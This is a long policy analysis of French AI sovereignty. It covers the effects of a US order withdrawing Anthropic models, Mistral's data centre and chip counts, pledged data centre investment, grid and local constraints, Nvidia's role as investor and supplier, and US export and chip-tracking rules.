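Cybersecurity was an exception. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, so defenders who lost it had no full substitute. According to British MP Al Carns, researchers in Britain were studying the withdrawn technology and hospitals were piloting it. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that an order meant to stop attackers hurt defenders.

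Losing every American model at once would be far worse. Anthropic alone reportedly has more than 300,000 business customers, and its revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa has grown more than ninefold in a year. Jonas Geiping, an AI researcher in Tübingen, warned that a cut-off could seriously damage the European economy if companies' processes no longer worked without strong AI. Such dependence becomes more likely as companies hand more of their work to AI agents. Lescure's warning about prosperity therefore makes more sense as a forecast about total dependence than as a description of what happened in June.

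### What a French model would have changed

A French model would have made little difference in June. Customers who lost Fable 5 still had Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Both were probably stronger than Mistral's models, which Geiping said had "fallen far behind" over the previous two years. A domestic model guarantees French users a minimum level of capability, which matters only when they have lost access to every better model.

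Downloaded models and domestic models protect against different risks, though politicians tend to treat them as the same protection. Nobody can withdraw a downloaded model, wherever it comes from, but after a year or two a copy of today's best model may be a poor substitute for what competitors use. A domestic developer can supply newer models, and American export officials have no direct say over them. But if the developer offers them only as a hosted service, its customers still depend on its decisions and its survival.

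The best protection would be a French developer that keeps publishing competitive open weights. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen doubts that Europe can count on this. He warns that commercial companies may stop releasing open weights, so Europe would need several providers of its own. That would cost far more than supporting Mistral alone.

### Cheaper forms of insurance

An insurance calculation shows what the price depends on. Let *p* be the yearly probability of a total cut-off, *L* the loss it would cause, and *s* the share of that loss that a domestic model would prevent beyond what cheaper measures already prevent. As insurance alone, the model is worth its yearly cost *c* if

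*p* × *L* × *s* > *c*

Suppose France spends its €655 million over five years, or €131 million a year, and the chance of a total cut-off is 5% a year. If a domestic model prevents an extra 20% of the loss, the spending pays for itself when *L* exceeds €13.1 billion, roughly 0.4% of French annual output. If the extra share is only 2%, *L* has to exceed €131 billion. The break-even loss therefore depends heavily on how good the alternatives to a domestic model are. The probability and the shares are invented, and the real programme also pays for research, infrastructure and public services, which have value without any cut-off. Its budget alone would not cover a frontier model.

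Using several American suppliers is the easiest option. It would have been enough in June, when only Anthropic's models disappeared. It would also work well if the order partly continued the administration's feud with Anthropic, as some observers suspected. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models after a dispute over military contracts (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). But a second American supplier offers little protection against a general American policy, and OpenAI's restricted release came only two weeks after the order.

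Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute does not believe Europe can compete with models like Fable 5. He would secure access through contracts tied to investments in data centres, backed by credible trade threats. A contract with Anthropic would not have helped in June, because the company had to obey the order whatever it had promised its customers. The plan would therefore depend mainly on the trade threat, which France cannot make alone because the EU conducts trade policy for its members. Euronews (2026) suggested another safeguard, pooling Europe's computing power with that of countries such as Britain, Canada and Japan.

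For most companies, the best alternative is a Chinese open-weight model. The top ones are stronger than Mistral's, and Washington cannot withdraw a copy stored on a French disk. A company could store one now, test it on its own work every few months and use it only in an emergency. The fear of hidden flaws is a strong reason to keep such a model away from weapons, intelligence work or the defence of critical networks, but a much weaker reason for an insurer to avoid using one as a temporary replacement for summarising claims.

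The case for paying for a French model is therefore strongest where the state can accept neither the risk of an American cutoff nor a model developed in China. Elsewhere, a business can first ask, as Nachez does, which uses could survive an interruption, and buy protection only for the rest. Any stored model also needs GPUs to run on. If all American services stopped on the same day, thousands of French organisations would look for computing capacity at once, and most would not have reserved any.

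## How much AI computing capacity France has and who owns it

French organisations would find few GPUs at home after an American cut-off. Three French operators have published chip counts: Mistral, the cloud company Scaleway and the public supercomputer Jean Zay. Together they report roughly 20,000 recent Nvidia GPUs, about 90% of them at a Mistral site south of Paris that may not be full yet. American and other foreign companies also run GPUs in French data centres but do not say how many, so the national total is unknown.

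Investors have announced about 10 GW of new data centres in France, more than 200 times what Mistral's site will draw at full capacity, but hardly any of this has been built. The table sorts the main projects by how close they are to completion.

| Project | Stage in early December 2026 | Power and chips | Owners and funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, Bruyères-le-Châtel | Operating since February 2026; bank loan signed in March for more chips | 44 MW and probably 18,000 Nvidia GPUs when full | Mistral (chips), Eclairion (builder), seven banks |
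| Jean Zay supercomputer | Operating | Over 1,000 Nvidia Hopper GPUs in 2025 | French state |
| Scaleway | Operating | Over 1,000 Hopper GPUs in 2025, newer ones since | Scaleway |
| Campus AI, Fouju | Officially under construction; first phase due in 2028 | 1.4 GW planned | MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral, Nvidia |
| Nebius, Béthune | Announced; full operation due by 2027 | 240 MW | Nebius (Netherlands) |
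| SoftBank, northern France and elsewhere | Announced; 3.1 GW due by 2031 | 5 GW | SoftBank (Japan) |
| Brookfield, Cambrai and Escaudain | Announced | No total published | Brookfield (Canada), through Data4 |
| Verne and Ardian, Paris region | Announced; half due by 2030 | 500 MW | British and French companies |
| Phoenix Group, Lyon and elsewhere | Announced | 18 MW at first, 500 MW in the long run | Phoenix (United Arab Emirates), with DC Max |
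| EU gigafactory | French consortium bidding | Not public | Eight French companies, with EU and state support |

### The Mistral site and its loan

The largest French-run site grew out of Mistral's June 2025 partnership with Nvidia. Mistral runs it as a cloud service called Mistral Compute, where customers can rent GPUs or use finished models. Mensch promised the service would be "completely independent", Free Malaysia Today reported. He meant independent of American cloud providers, since the chips were American from the start. In its launch announcement, Mistral argued that AI infrastructure should not belong to "two or three powerful companies".

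Construction went quickly. According to Mistral's *The frontier AI cloud*, the first racks arrived in July 2025, the machines were serving customers' live requests by February 2026, and the first outside customers joined in March.

At the end of that month Mistral borrowed $830 million (€722 million) to buy 13,800 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which would bring the computing equipment on the site to 44 MW. *Mistral réunit 722 millions d'euros pour financer l'achat de 13 800 GPU* (Laurent, 2026) lists the lenders as Bpifrance, BNP Paribas, Crédit Agricole, HSBC, La Banque Postale, Natixis and the Japanese bank MUFG. Mistral did not disclose the interest rate or repayment terms. Eclairion, a French specialist in high-density data centres, built the site, so Mistral controls the machines but depends on another company for the premises.

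The loan works out at about $60,000 per chip. If a chip brings in revenue for five years, it must earn $12,000 a year, or $1.37 an hour, to cover that amount, before interest, electricity and staff. A chip that is idle half the time must earn twice as much for each hour it is used, and newer chips will push rental prices down well before the five years are over. Mistral therefore needs customers who commit early and for a long time.

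In *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026), Mistral introduced European Compute Units, which customers use to pay for computing that the company will build later. Customers sign up for around five years and cannot leave early, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet*. The first buyers were ASML, Amadeus, Capgemini, the shipping group CMA CGM and Caisse des Dépôts, a French state financial institution. Stanciuc points out that ASML is also a major shareholder in Mistral, so its order is weaker evidence of demand than one from an unconnected company would be.

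Mistral has two larger targets, 200 MW by 2027 and up to 1 GW by 2030, but both are for Europe as a whole. Part of the growth will be in Sweden, with the data centre company EcoDataCenter. In February Mistral described that site as "in motion" but didn't give its power or cost. A Swedish data centre is under EU law and outside direct American control, so it fits most definitions of European sovereignty, but it would not satisfy a minister who wants the machines in France.

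### How many chips does Mistral have?

The published chip counts seem to contradict one another:

- In June 2025 NVIDIA planned 18,000 Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra GPUs for the first phase.
- In March 2026 Mistral borrowed money for 13,800 chips.
- In mid-2026 NVIDIA wrote, in a post on French AI, that the first deployment was already operating with 18,000 "GB200 systems".
- In October 2026 Mistral presented Large 4, which it had trained on 4,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs in its own European data centres, according to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*.

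They are consistent if 18,000 is the total for the full site. GB200 systems contain Blackwell GPUs and GB300 systems contain Blackwell Ultra GPUs, the two types in the 2025 plan. Subtracting the 13,800 GB300s from 18,000 leaves 4,200 GB200s, close to the 3,800 that Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) gives for training Large 4. The order of delivery also fits, since the GB200s came in July 2025 and the first GB300s in December. Dividing 44 MW by 18,000 gives 2.4 kW per GPU, which is also reasonable for this generation. Neither company has confirmed this reading.

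Nvidia's figure of "18,000 GB200 systems" cannot be literally true. The smallest unit with that name has two GPUs, so 18,000 of them would contain 36,000 GPUs and need well over 44 MW. A full rack has 72 GPUs, which would bring the total to 1.3 million. Most likely somebody in Nvidia's marketing department took the planned total from 2025 and described it as installed. Journalists had done the same a year earlier. The Decoder's *Mistral AI launches Mistral Compute to deliver private AI infrastructure* described the service as already using 18,000 chips, although the first racks were still to come.

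Between about 4,000 and 18,000 GPUs are in operation. Mistral could not have trained Large 4 with fewer than about 4,000. The banks agreed to the loan eight months ago, long enough for most of the remaining chips to have arrived, but Mistral has not said whether they have.

### Scaleway and Jean Zay

The other two French operators are much smaller. In 2025 Nvidia said each had more than a thousand Hopper GPUs, the generation before Blackwell. That was enough at the time for Nvidia to call Scaleway's computing capacity the largest of any European cloud. Scaleway has since added B300 GPUs, a Blackwell Ultra model, but has not published how many.

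Jean Zay belongs to the state, which bought it through the public company GENCI, and a computing centre of the national research organisation CNRS operates it for researchers and start-ups. It supported more than 1,400 AI projects in 2024, and Mistral was among its users. Jean Zay is the only machine here that the government could reassign in an emergency without negotiating with a company, but it could not run enough copies of Large 4 to serve French business. That model has a trillion parameters, which take up about 1,000 gigabytes in a common compressed format. A Hopper GPU typically has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy needs at least 13 GPUs, and in practice 16. A thousand GPUs could run about 60 copies, enough for a few ministries.

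### From megawatts to GPUs

To compare the new sites with Mistral's, we assume that a training cluster of 3,800 GPUs needs 10 MW, or about 2.6 kW per GPU. This is higher than the earlier rough figure of 1.5 to 2 kW because it includes power for storage, general-purpose servers and a reserve. The table shows both, using 1.75 kW, the midpoint of the earlier range, as the lower figure.

| Site or target | GPUs at 2.6 kW each | GPUs at 1.75 kW each |
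|---|---|---|
| Bruyères-le-Châtel, 44 MW | 17,000 | 25,000 |
| Mistral's European target for 2027, 200 MW | 76,000 | 114,000 |
| Campus AI at Fouju, 1.4 GW | 530,000 | 800,000 |

The estimates assume that all the power goes to AI equipment of the current generation. This is nearly true for the 44 MW, because Laurent's figure covers only computing equipment. The 1.4 GW may include cooling, in which case it would power fewer GPUs. It would also power fewer if later GPUs each draw more power, as new generations usually have, though each one would do more work.

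Mistral spent about two months training Large 4 on 4,000 GPUs, according to Franzen. If the work could be divided perfectly, 18,000 GPUs would do it in 13 days and 530,000 in about 11 hours. In practice, a developer with as many chips as Fouju would train a far larger model or run many experiments at once, which is where Mistral's American competitors have their advantage.

### €109 billion, and then €110 billion

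Macron announced the first large round of pledges, worth €109 billion, at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. Most of this is planned private investment, not public spending. The state had put a little over €2.5 billion into AI research, technology and innovation through its France 2030 programme by June 2026, according to Business France's *9th Summit Press Kit* (2026), published for the annual Choose France investment summit.

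That summit brought the second round, with an official total of €93 billion for 71 projects of all kinds, as Reuters' *Factbox-Major investment pledges at Choose France summit* also reports. *France attracted over EUR110 billion in AI and data center pledges* (Chang, 2026) gives a higher figure for AI and data centres alone. Most of the difference comes from how SoftBank's pledge is counted. SoftBank Group (2026) promised up to €75 billion for 5 GW but presented only the first phase, €45 billion for 3.1 GW, as part of the summit. The full €75 billion and the other data centre projects add up to about €110 billion.

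SoftBank's remaining €30 billion is the least certain part of the pledges. ActuIA reports that it is conditional on the success of the first phase, and webhosting.today's *SoftBank pledged €75 billion to build AI data centers in France* (2026) notes that the company has neither named the additional sites nor set binding dates. The 2025 and 2026 pledges also overlap. Brookfield's €30 billion in 2026 includes the €20 billion it pledged in 2025, so adding up the headline figures counts that €20 billion twice.

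Business France reports that 11 of the 13 companies that made pledges in 2025 had secured at least one location a year later. The same report gives the power that developers have secured as 6 GW on one page and 15 GW on another, without explaining the difference. A developer with secured power has a place in the plans of the grid operator, RTE, but may not have started building.

Investors can back out of pledges to build data centres in France, as happened at Bosquel, a village in the north. Fluidstack, a British company that had become American, planned a data centre there worth around $10 billion. By March 2026 it had reportedly chosen sites in the United States instead, according to Laurent. SoftBank Group and the French company Sesterce later won the right to develop a 1 GW campus there, perhaps because a prepared site with a grid connection is now worth more than any one investor's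 promise.

### Fouju

Campus AI is the project with the closest ties to both Mistral and Nvidia. The two companies are partners in it with Bpifrance and MGX, an investment fund from Abu Dhabi. They plan a 1.4 GW campus near Fouju, south-east of Paris, at a cost of €50 billion. At the 2026 summit, MGX and Bpifrance raised the target to as much as 3 GW across several sites, with about €7.5 billion for a second site, not yet chosen.

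It is unclear how much work has started at Fouju. Business France described the campus on 1 June as under construction. Four days later the news agency AFP, in TerraDaily's *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears*, called it a planned facility and reported on a public consultation about it. The partners may have started preparing the ground but not putting up the buildings. They expect to finish the first phase in 2028.

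The power figures differ as well. The regional environment authority estimated that the 11 planned buildings would draw around 850 MW, well short of 1.4 GW. The most dependable figure is the 700 MW that RTE's first connection will supply, because the partners and RTE signed an agreement for it in January. That would still be enough for about 270,000 GPUs, or 15 times as many as Mistral's present site has.

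### Who will own the new capacity

Five of the groups at the 2026 summit gave power figures for their projects in France: 5 GW for SoftBank, up to 3 GW for Campus AI, 500 MW each for Phoenix and for Verne with Ardian, and 240 MW for Nebius. None of these projects is wholly French. Of the 9.2 GW total, foreign companies lead projects with 5.7 GW, and the other 3.5 GW belongs to partnerships between French and foreign investors.

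The prices suggest that the owner of a building will often not own the chips inside it. Mistral is paying €722 million for chips that need about 36 MW, or €20 billion per gigawatt for chips alone. SoftBank's first phase costs €14.5 billion per gigawatt, including the buildings, and Verne and Ardian plan to spend up to €10 billion per gigawatt. Unless SoftBank, Verne and Ardian pay much less than Mistral for chips, their budgets cannot cover all the chips their sites could hold, so tenants will have to bring their own or somebody will have to raise more money. The budgets for Fouju and Nebius's site, at well over €30 billion per gigawatt, probably include chips.

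The companies that rent the data centres therefore matter more to French sovereignty than the summit's list of investors. An American developer could fill a Japanese-owned building in Dunkirk with its own GPUs and run closed models on them. France would gain construction work, taxes and electricity sales but no say over the models, and a French company that needed computing in a crisis could not simply take over the machines. Mistral and Bpifrance are at least partners in the Fouju project, though the partners have not published their shares or said how much of the computing Mistral may use.

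A European programme could produce a site with more public influence. On 30 July 2026 the EU opened a call for up to seven "gigafactories", which are very large, publicly supported AI data centres. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) cites the Commission's estimate that each will need at least €4–5 billion, so seven would cost around €30 billion. Most of the money has to come from companies. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reports that only about €1 billion of public money is committed, while Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories* reports a planned EU investment of €5 billion. France intends to contribute €100 million, which is a seventh of the size of Mistral's chip loan.

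Eight French companies want to host one of the sites. NVIDIA wrote in mid-2026 that they had submitted a bid, but the formal call opened later, so this was probably an expression of interest. DigiTimes had reported in May that a French consortium called AION was preparing to bid for a €10 billion campus. The EU does not seem to have chosen any winners by early December. Even a winning French bid would not settle where the chips come from, and Stan expects them to remain American.

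### Two months of American spending

Amazon plans to invest about $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (Fortune, October 2026). Together, that is up to about $740 billion. At that rate, the €109 billion (about $127 billion) that France announced in 2025 would cover the four companies' investments for about two months, and Mistral's loan would cover them for about ten hours.

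This comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. The American figures are worldwide, so some of the money goes into European data centres, and Amazon's total includes warehouses and delivery. France's economy is also about a ninth the size of the American one, so a fairer comparison would be with a ninth of the $740 billion, or about $82 billion a year. If investors spend the €109 billion evenly over five years, that is about $25 billion a year, less than a third of that amount. This assumes that every pledged project is built, and Fluidstack's was not.

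France could still have enough computing to run good open-weight models for the civil service, the armed forces and critical companies. That might take only tens of thousands of GPUs under French control, which Mistral could plausibly have in 2027. Competing to train the best model in the world would take far more chips, so France would need the pledged gigawatts of computing capacity, and French developers would need to be able to afford to use it.

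### Huang's tenfold promise

Huang promised a tenfold rise in Europe's AI computing capacity by June 2027. If capacity grew at a steady rate over the two years, it would slightly more than triple each year, and Europe would now have five to six times as much as when he made the promise.

Nobody seems to have published a measurement that would show whether capacity grows tenfold. Huang gave no starting figure or unit. The unit matters because a new GPU does several times as much arithmetic per watt as an old one, so capacity could grow tenfold in arithmetic but much less in megawatts. Tom's Hardware reported at the time that Nvidia was planning more than 3,000 exaflops of Blackwell computing for Europe (an exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations a second). Nvidia rates the GPUs in its GB200 systems at up to 0.02 exaflops each for the least precise kind of arithmetic, so the plan amounted to at least 150,000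 GPUs. Mistral's 18,000 would be at most 12% of them.

If the promise is behind schedule, the French projects will not do much to help meet it on time. Fouju's first phase is due a year too late, and most of SoftBank's and Verne's capacity will come around 2030. The main projects that could help are Mistral's site, any other capacity Mistral opens as it builds up to 200 MW, and Nebius's data centre at Béthune.

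Macron's office estimated in 2025 that Europe hosted less than 5% of the world's computing power but used 20%. If Europe's capacity rose tenfold over two years while the world's rose fivefold, Europe's share would only double, to less than 10%.

### Nuclear power and the queue for the grid

France's main attraction for data centre developers is its electricity. According to Business France, more than 95% of the country's output is low-carbon, mostly nuclear, and its electricity surplus is the largest in the EU. Nuclear power suits data centres because reactors can run steadily day and night, much as large training clusters do. Developers in France can claim low emissions without waiting for a new wind farm, and investors have repeatedly given this as a reason for choosing the country.

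The pledged data centres could use almost all of France's surplus electricity. Ten gigawatts of data centres running at full power all year would use 88 terawatt-hours (TWh), and France's net exports in 2024 were around 90 TWh. In practice, data centres draw less than their maximum, and most of these will open gradually if they open at all. Business France also expects electricity output to grow by 2% a year, or roughly 11 TWh, which is nearly enough to supply one more 1.4 GW campus each year. But homes, cars and factories will also need more electricity if the government's plan to replace oil and gas succeeds.

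Stan (2026) reports in *France's energy advantage is its AI edge, if it keeps it* that Mistral wants France to keep its cheap nuclear power for European companies and not sell it to American ones. Mistral has a point, because every connection that RTE gives to a foreign tenant is one that a French developer cannot use. But Mistral would benefit directly from such a rule, and it is too small to use more than a fraction of the power. If France turned foreign companies away now, it would lose most of the investment it has just announced and export the electricity instead.

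For the next few years, grid connections will limit construction more than electricity generation will. A large campus needs a link to the 400-kilovolt transmission network, with new substations and sometimes new lines. RTE has created a fast-track procedure for sites above 400 MW, which cuts the wait to three or four years. It covers five sites so far: Bosquel with 1,000 MW, and Escaudain, Fouju, Dunkirk and Montereau with 700 MW each. These connections total 3.8 GW and are due in 2028 or 2029. Unless RTE adds more sites, that total is a reasonable upper limit on what the largest projects can use this decade. Developers can save time by taking over old power station sites, which already have strong connections. The state-owned electricity company EDF has chosen SoftBank as preferred bidder for a 400 MW data centre on one such site, according to webhosting.today.

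The other obstacle is opposition from neighbours. At Fouju, about 100 people held a protest picnic in May. A local environmental group objects to the 613 backup generators, whose regular tests will pollute the air, and fears that the cooling systems will release long-lasting chemicals and heat up the surroundings. The mayor, Jonathan Wochenmayer, admits that there is no plan to reuse all the waste heat but looks forward to millions of euros a year in tax for a municipality whose annual budget is currently €650,000. The backers promise 300 to 500 permanent jobs, which is few for a €50 billion project.

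A dispute may be starting at Gauriaguet, near Bordeaux, over a planned 400 MW data centre. The association Data for Good estimates that it would use as much electricity as 730,000 homes and as much water as 209,000 people (Loupia, 2026, *Un seul data center girondin pèserait 92 % de la puissance*). Comparisons with homes depend heavily on the method. AFP equated Fouju's 850 MW with only 200,000 homes, but Data for Good's method would give about 1.5 million. The association apparently compares electricity use over a whole year, which is the better measure for a data centre that runs continuously. AFP's figure makes more sense as a comparison of peak demand.

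Under a law of 26 May 2026, large data centres can qualify as projects of major national interest. The state can then change local planning documents itself, grant building permission with the municipality's agreement, give the site priority for a grid connection and exempt it from some rules on protected species. This should shorten the paperwork, but RTE will still need until 2028 or 2029 to connect the five fast-track sites.

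## Nvidia as investor and supplier

The three French operators that publish chip counts all use Nvidia GPUs, and Nvidia is a partner in the planned campus at Fouju. It also owns part of Mistral, gives French developers free software and works on models with some of them. Nvidia earns money directly from some of these activities and hopes to gain customers from most of the others, though press reports often describe them all as help for France.

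### What Nvidia sells, funds and gives away

| Form of help | French example | Who pays | Sale, investment or gift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 13,800 GB300s for Mistral | The customer | Sale |
| Equity | Stakes in Mistral and, since October, pledges to four start-ups | Nvidia, in return for shares | Investment |
| Software | CUDA and the NeMo training tools | Mostly nobody | Free, but CUDA supports only Nvidia's chips |
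| Joint model development | Nemotron Coalition | Each member bears its own costs, as far as anyone outside can tell | Exchange |
| Start-up programmes | Inception and Connect | Nvidia, and in one case the French state | Partly a gift |

The clearest gift of Huang's October tour, the $250 million of computing, went to British universities.

LINAGORA, a French open-source software company, used Nvidia's free NeMo and Nemotron libraries to build Luciole, a family of language models with up to 23 billion parameters and a strong focus on French. According to Nvidia, LINAGORA trained the models on the state's Jean Zay supercomputer and publishes them along with their training data. Offering free software also helps Nvidia, because developers who learn its tools are more likely to buy its chips.

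Nvidia also gets some help in return through the Nemotron Coalition, a group of companies that develop open models with it. Mistral, a founding member, contributes its expertise in training models and in handling images as well as text. H Company, a Paris start-up, mostly receives help. Its Holotron agents operate ordinary software through the screen, as a person would. The company builds them on Nemotron models and relies on Nvidia for better versions of those models. Nvidia can afford to give models away because people need GPUs, which Nvidia sells, to run them.

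Inception and Connect are Nvidia's support programmes for start-ups and software companies. In France they work with AI Factory France, led by the public company GENCI, to get start-ups such as Pleias and Ryax Technologies onto national supercomputers, including Jean Zay. French taxpayers therefore fund the computing time, which is the most expensive part of this help.

### Nvidia's stakes in Mistral and other French companies

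Nvidia joined 37 European funding rounds between 2015 and early November 2026, 22 of them in 2026, according to Tech.eu's investor profile *Nvidia* (2026). Ten of the rounds were French. Mistral and Pigment account for two each, and the others are Doctolib, Entalpic, Genesis AI, Gradium, Scintil Photonics and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Such counts are approximate, as the profile lists eight European rounds for 2025 while Butcher counted 14.

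Mistral's two rounds raised €4.7 billion, about 90% of the disclosed total for the French companies. These sums include every investor's money, and Nvidia has not published its share. In the first round, which raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, ASML said it was investing €1.3 billion. That left at most about €400 million for Nvidia and all the other participants, which would have bought 3.4% of Mistral at the round's €11.7 billion valuation. No similar limit is available for the €3 billion round of September 2026.

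Nvidia holds too small a stake to direct Mistral, but it has much more influence as the supplier that decides how many chips Mistral gets and when.

The same profile casts some doubt on the $8 billion that Huang said Nvidia had invested in Europe over the past year. The rounds since October 2025 with published amounts total at most €14.5 billion from all investors. If Huang's figure (about €6.9 billion) were all equity in these rounds, Nvidia would have provided nearly half the money, although Samsung led the largest one. Either Tech.eu is missing some large deals or Huang was counting more than equity.

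### How an investment returns as chip sales

In vendor financing, a supplier invests in its customers or lends to them, and they spend some of the money on its products. Suppose, with invented figures, that Nvidia invests in a French cloud company:

1. Nvidia buys €100 million of new shares in the company.
2. With Nvidia as a shareholder, the company finds it easier to borrow, and banks lend it €300 million.
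3. The company spends €320 million on Nvidia systems and €80 million on premises, power and staff.
4. Nvidia records €320 million in sales. If the systems cost it €100 million to make, it earns €220 million.

A quarter of the company's money came from Nvidia, so €80 million of the €320 million is Nvidia's own money returning to it. The rest is new money from the banks. If the company fails before it repays them, Nvidia loses the €100 million it paid for the shares but is still €120 million ahead. The banks are left with used chips that have lost much of their value.

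Supplier financing is not inherently wrong. Aircraft makers have long helped airlines pay for planes, and a young cloud company may have no other way to get started. It becomes a problem when the supplier funds purchases that customers could not otherwise justify. Around 2000, the American telecoms manufacturer Lucent lent heavily to new telephone companies, many of which went bankrupt. Lucent lost both the loans and the future sales.

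Mistral's history resembles the example only loosely. Nvidia invested in Mistral in September 2025, six months before Mistral borrowed €722 million to buy Nvidia chips, but no published contract ties the investment to the purchase. The loan was also larger than any amount Nvidia could have contributed in that round, and Mistral would almost certainly have bought Nvidia chips anyway. Nebius, the Dutch company planning the data centre at Béthune, is closer to the example. Its main business is renting out Nvidia GPUs, and Tech.eu lists Nvidia among the investors in Nebius's €666 million round of December 2024.

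A longer loop runs through Europe's chip industry. ASML invested in Mistral, which buys from Nvidia. Nvidia pays the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make its chips, and TSMC buys its most advanced machines from ASML. Every company in this loop has many other customers, so the loop is far from closed.

### Circular demand and Nvidia's reply

Critics worry that Nvidia's sales make demand for AI look stronger than it is. If part of the revenue is Nvidia's own money, other investors may mistake it for independent demand and finance more data centres than customers will pay for. By November 2026, stock market investors were wondering whether the money and debt behind the AI boom would pay off, according to *The Federal Government Is Investigating Nvidia for “Accounting Issues”* (Tangermann, 2026).

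Nvidia has set up financing to help neoclouds (cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) buy its chips. This could expose it to an antitrust suit, according to LeMagIT's *La menace d’un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026). A neocloud that depends on Nvidia for both money and scarce chips has good reason not to try a competitor's.

Nvidia responded to the comparison with Lucent in a memo to financial analysts in November 2025. It said that it did not rely on vendor financing to increase revenue, that customers paid in less than two months on average, and that the companies it invested in earned most of their revenue from customers other than Nvidia. This is a good answer to the charge that Nvidia is repeating Lucent's mistake, since Nvidia mostly buys shares and gets paid quickly. It is a weaker answer to the concern about circular demand, because a customer can pay promptly with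 money Nvidia has just invested. The memo also predates more than half of Nvidia's European deals.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission is investigating Nvidia's accounting, but the inquiry is at an early stage and could end without charges. The New Indian Express' *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (2026), an AFP report, mentions a change in how Nvidia reports sales by country, as well as its dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US authorities have investigated over suspected chip shipments to China. It is unclear whether either prompted the inquiry, and AFP does not mention vendor financing. Nvidia's share price fell more than 20% in the week to 20 November, according to the same report.

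A fall in demand would make chips cheaper, which would help Scaleway and the French state. Mistral would be worse off, because it borrowed to buy at 2026 prices and would have to compete with companies that bought later for less. Its customers' five-year commitments would limit the harm.

Elon Musk raised a different worry after Huang resigned, writing that many of Nvidia's supply deals were "a handshake with Jensen, not a written contract". He gave no evidence, and he was writing about Nvidia's supply chain in general. Mistral's banks would probably not lend on the basis of an unwritten agreement.

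### The objection that France still depends on America

The financing could be entirely sound and France would still depend on Nvidia. The objection has three premises and a conclusion:

- France's most important AI chips come from one American company.
- The US government can restrict their supply.
- No substitute is ready.
- Therefore France does not fully control its AI, even when the model, the data centre and the operator are French.

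The first premise needs only a small qualification because France has some AMD chips and most of the manufacturing takes place in Asia, but Nvidia decides who gets its GPUs. The second premise is legally true, though current American rules are favorable to France.

### What US export rules mean for France

French companies can currently buy Nvidia's chips without an American licence, unless they have a parent in a restricted country. France is not on the list in the latest US rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule restores licence requirements for several groups of countries, including those under US arms embargoes, such as China, and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of smuggling, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

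The rule still affects French data centres, because it requires a licence when a data centre with advanced American chips provides "significant" computing to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. If the Paris subsidiary of a Chinese carmaker wanted to rent thousands of GPUs from Scaleway, Washington could forbid it, even though the machines, the operator and the customer would all be in France. The rule does not seem to prevent Scaleway from running a Chinese open-weight model for French customers, because the Chinese developer would receive no computing.

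The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said the rule should stop Chinese companies and others from getting around export limits through data centres in third countries. It also said the United States wants the whole world to adopt American technology for legitimate business. This commercial interest is France's best protection, because cutting off French buyers would cost Nvidia sales and push Europe to invest in competitors.

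But US export rules can change quickly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped chip exports to most countries. France was one of 18 exempt partners, while Poland and Portugal were not. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May, just before companies had to comply. In April it had also told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for chips it could no longer sell. The June order on Anthropic's models showed that the government was prepared to use a similar power against customers in allied countries.

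### Location checks

Congress is considering a further requirement that would apply in France. The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism for advanced chips exported to any foreign country, so that officials can tell whether someone has smuggled them to a forbidden destination. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes this wording from the version that a House committee passed in March. In July lawmakers moved three export-control measures aimed at China into the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The Chip Security Act was still under negotiation in mid-November, with the final text due in December.

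The department could choose among inspections, company attestations and signals from the chip. In the last method, a trusted server sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 2 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 200 kilometres away. A reply from Beijing to a server in Paris would take at least 80 milliseconds. A slow reply is only weak evidence that the chip is far away, because network delays can also cause it.

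Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared five kinds of checks and found that only physical inspections and timed signals were reliable enough. In the more than 10 million scenarios they then simulated, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signals did. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026), who interviewed one of the researchers, also cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

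Nvidia's trade association called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

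A location check does not give officials a way to disable a chip. The wording that Rehman quotes requires them to be able to detect diversion and does not mention disabling. But a French defence ministry may not want its computers to answer regular messages from an American-approved server, or to admit American inspectors. If the bill passes, France should ask for checks that a European authority can carry out itself.

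### If deliveries stopped

The first reply to the objection that France depends on Nvidia is that installed chips would keep working, which is largely true. A French company does not need Nvidia's permission to run a GPU it already owns. Nvidia wrote in August 2025 that its chips contain no kill switches or back doors. Outsiders cannot fully verify this, but an operator can block any remote command by disconnecting a sensitive cluster from the internet.

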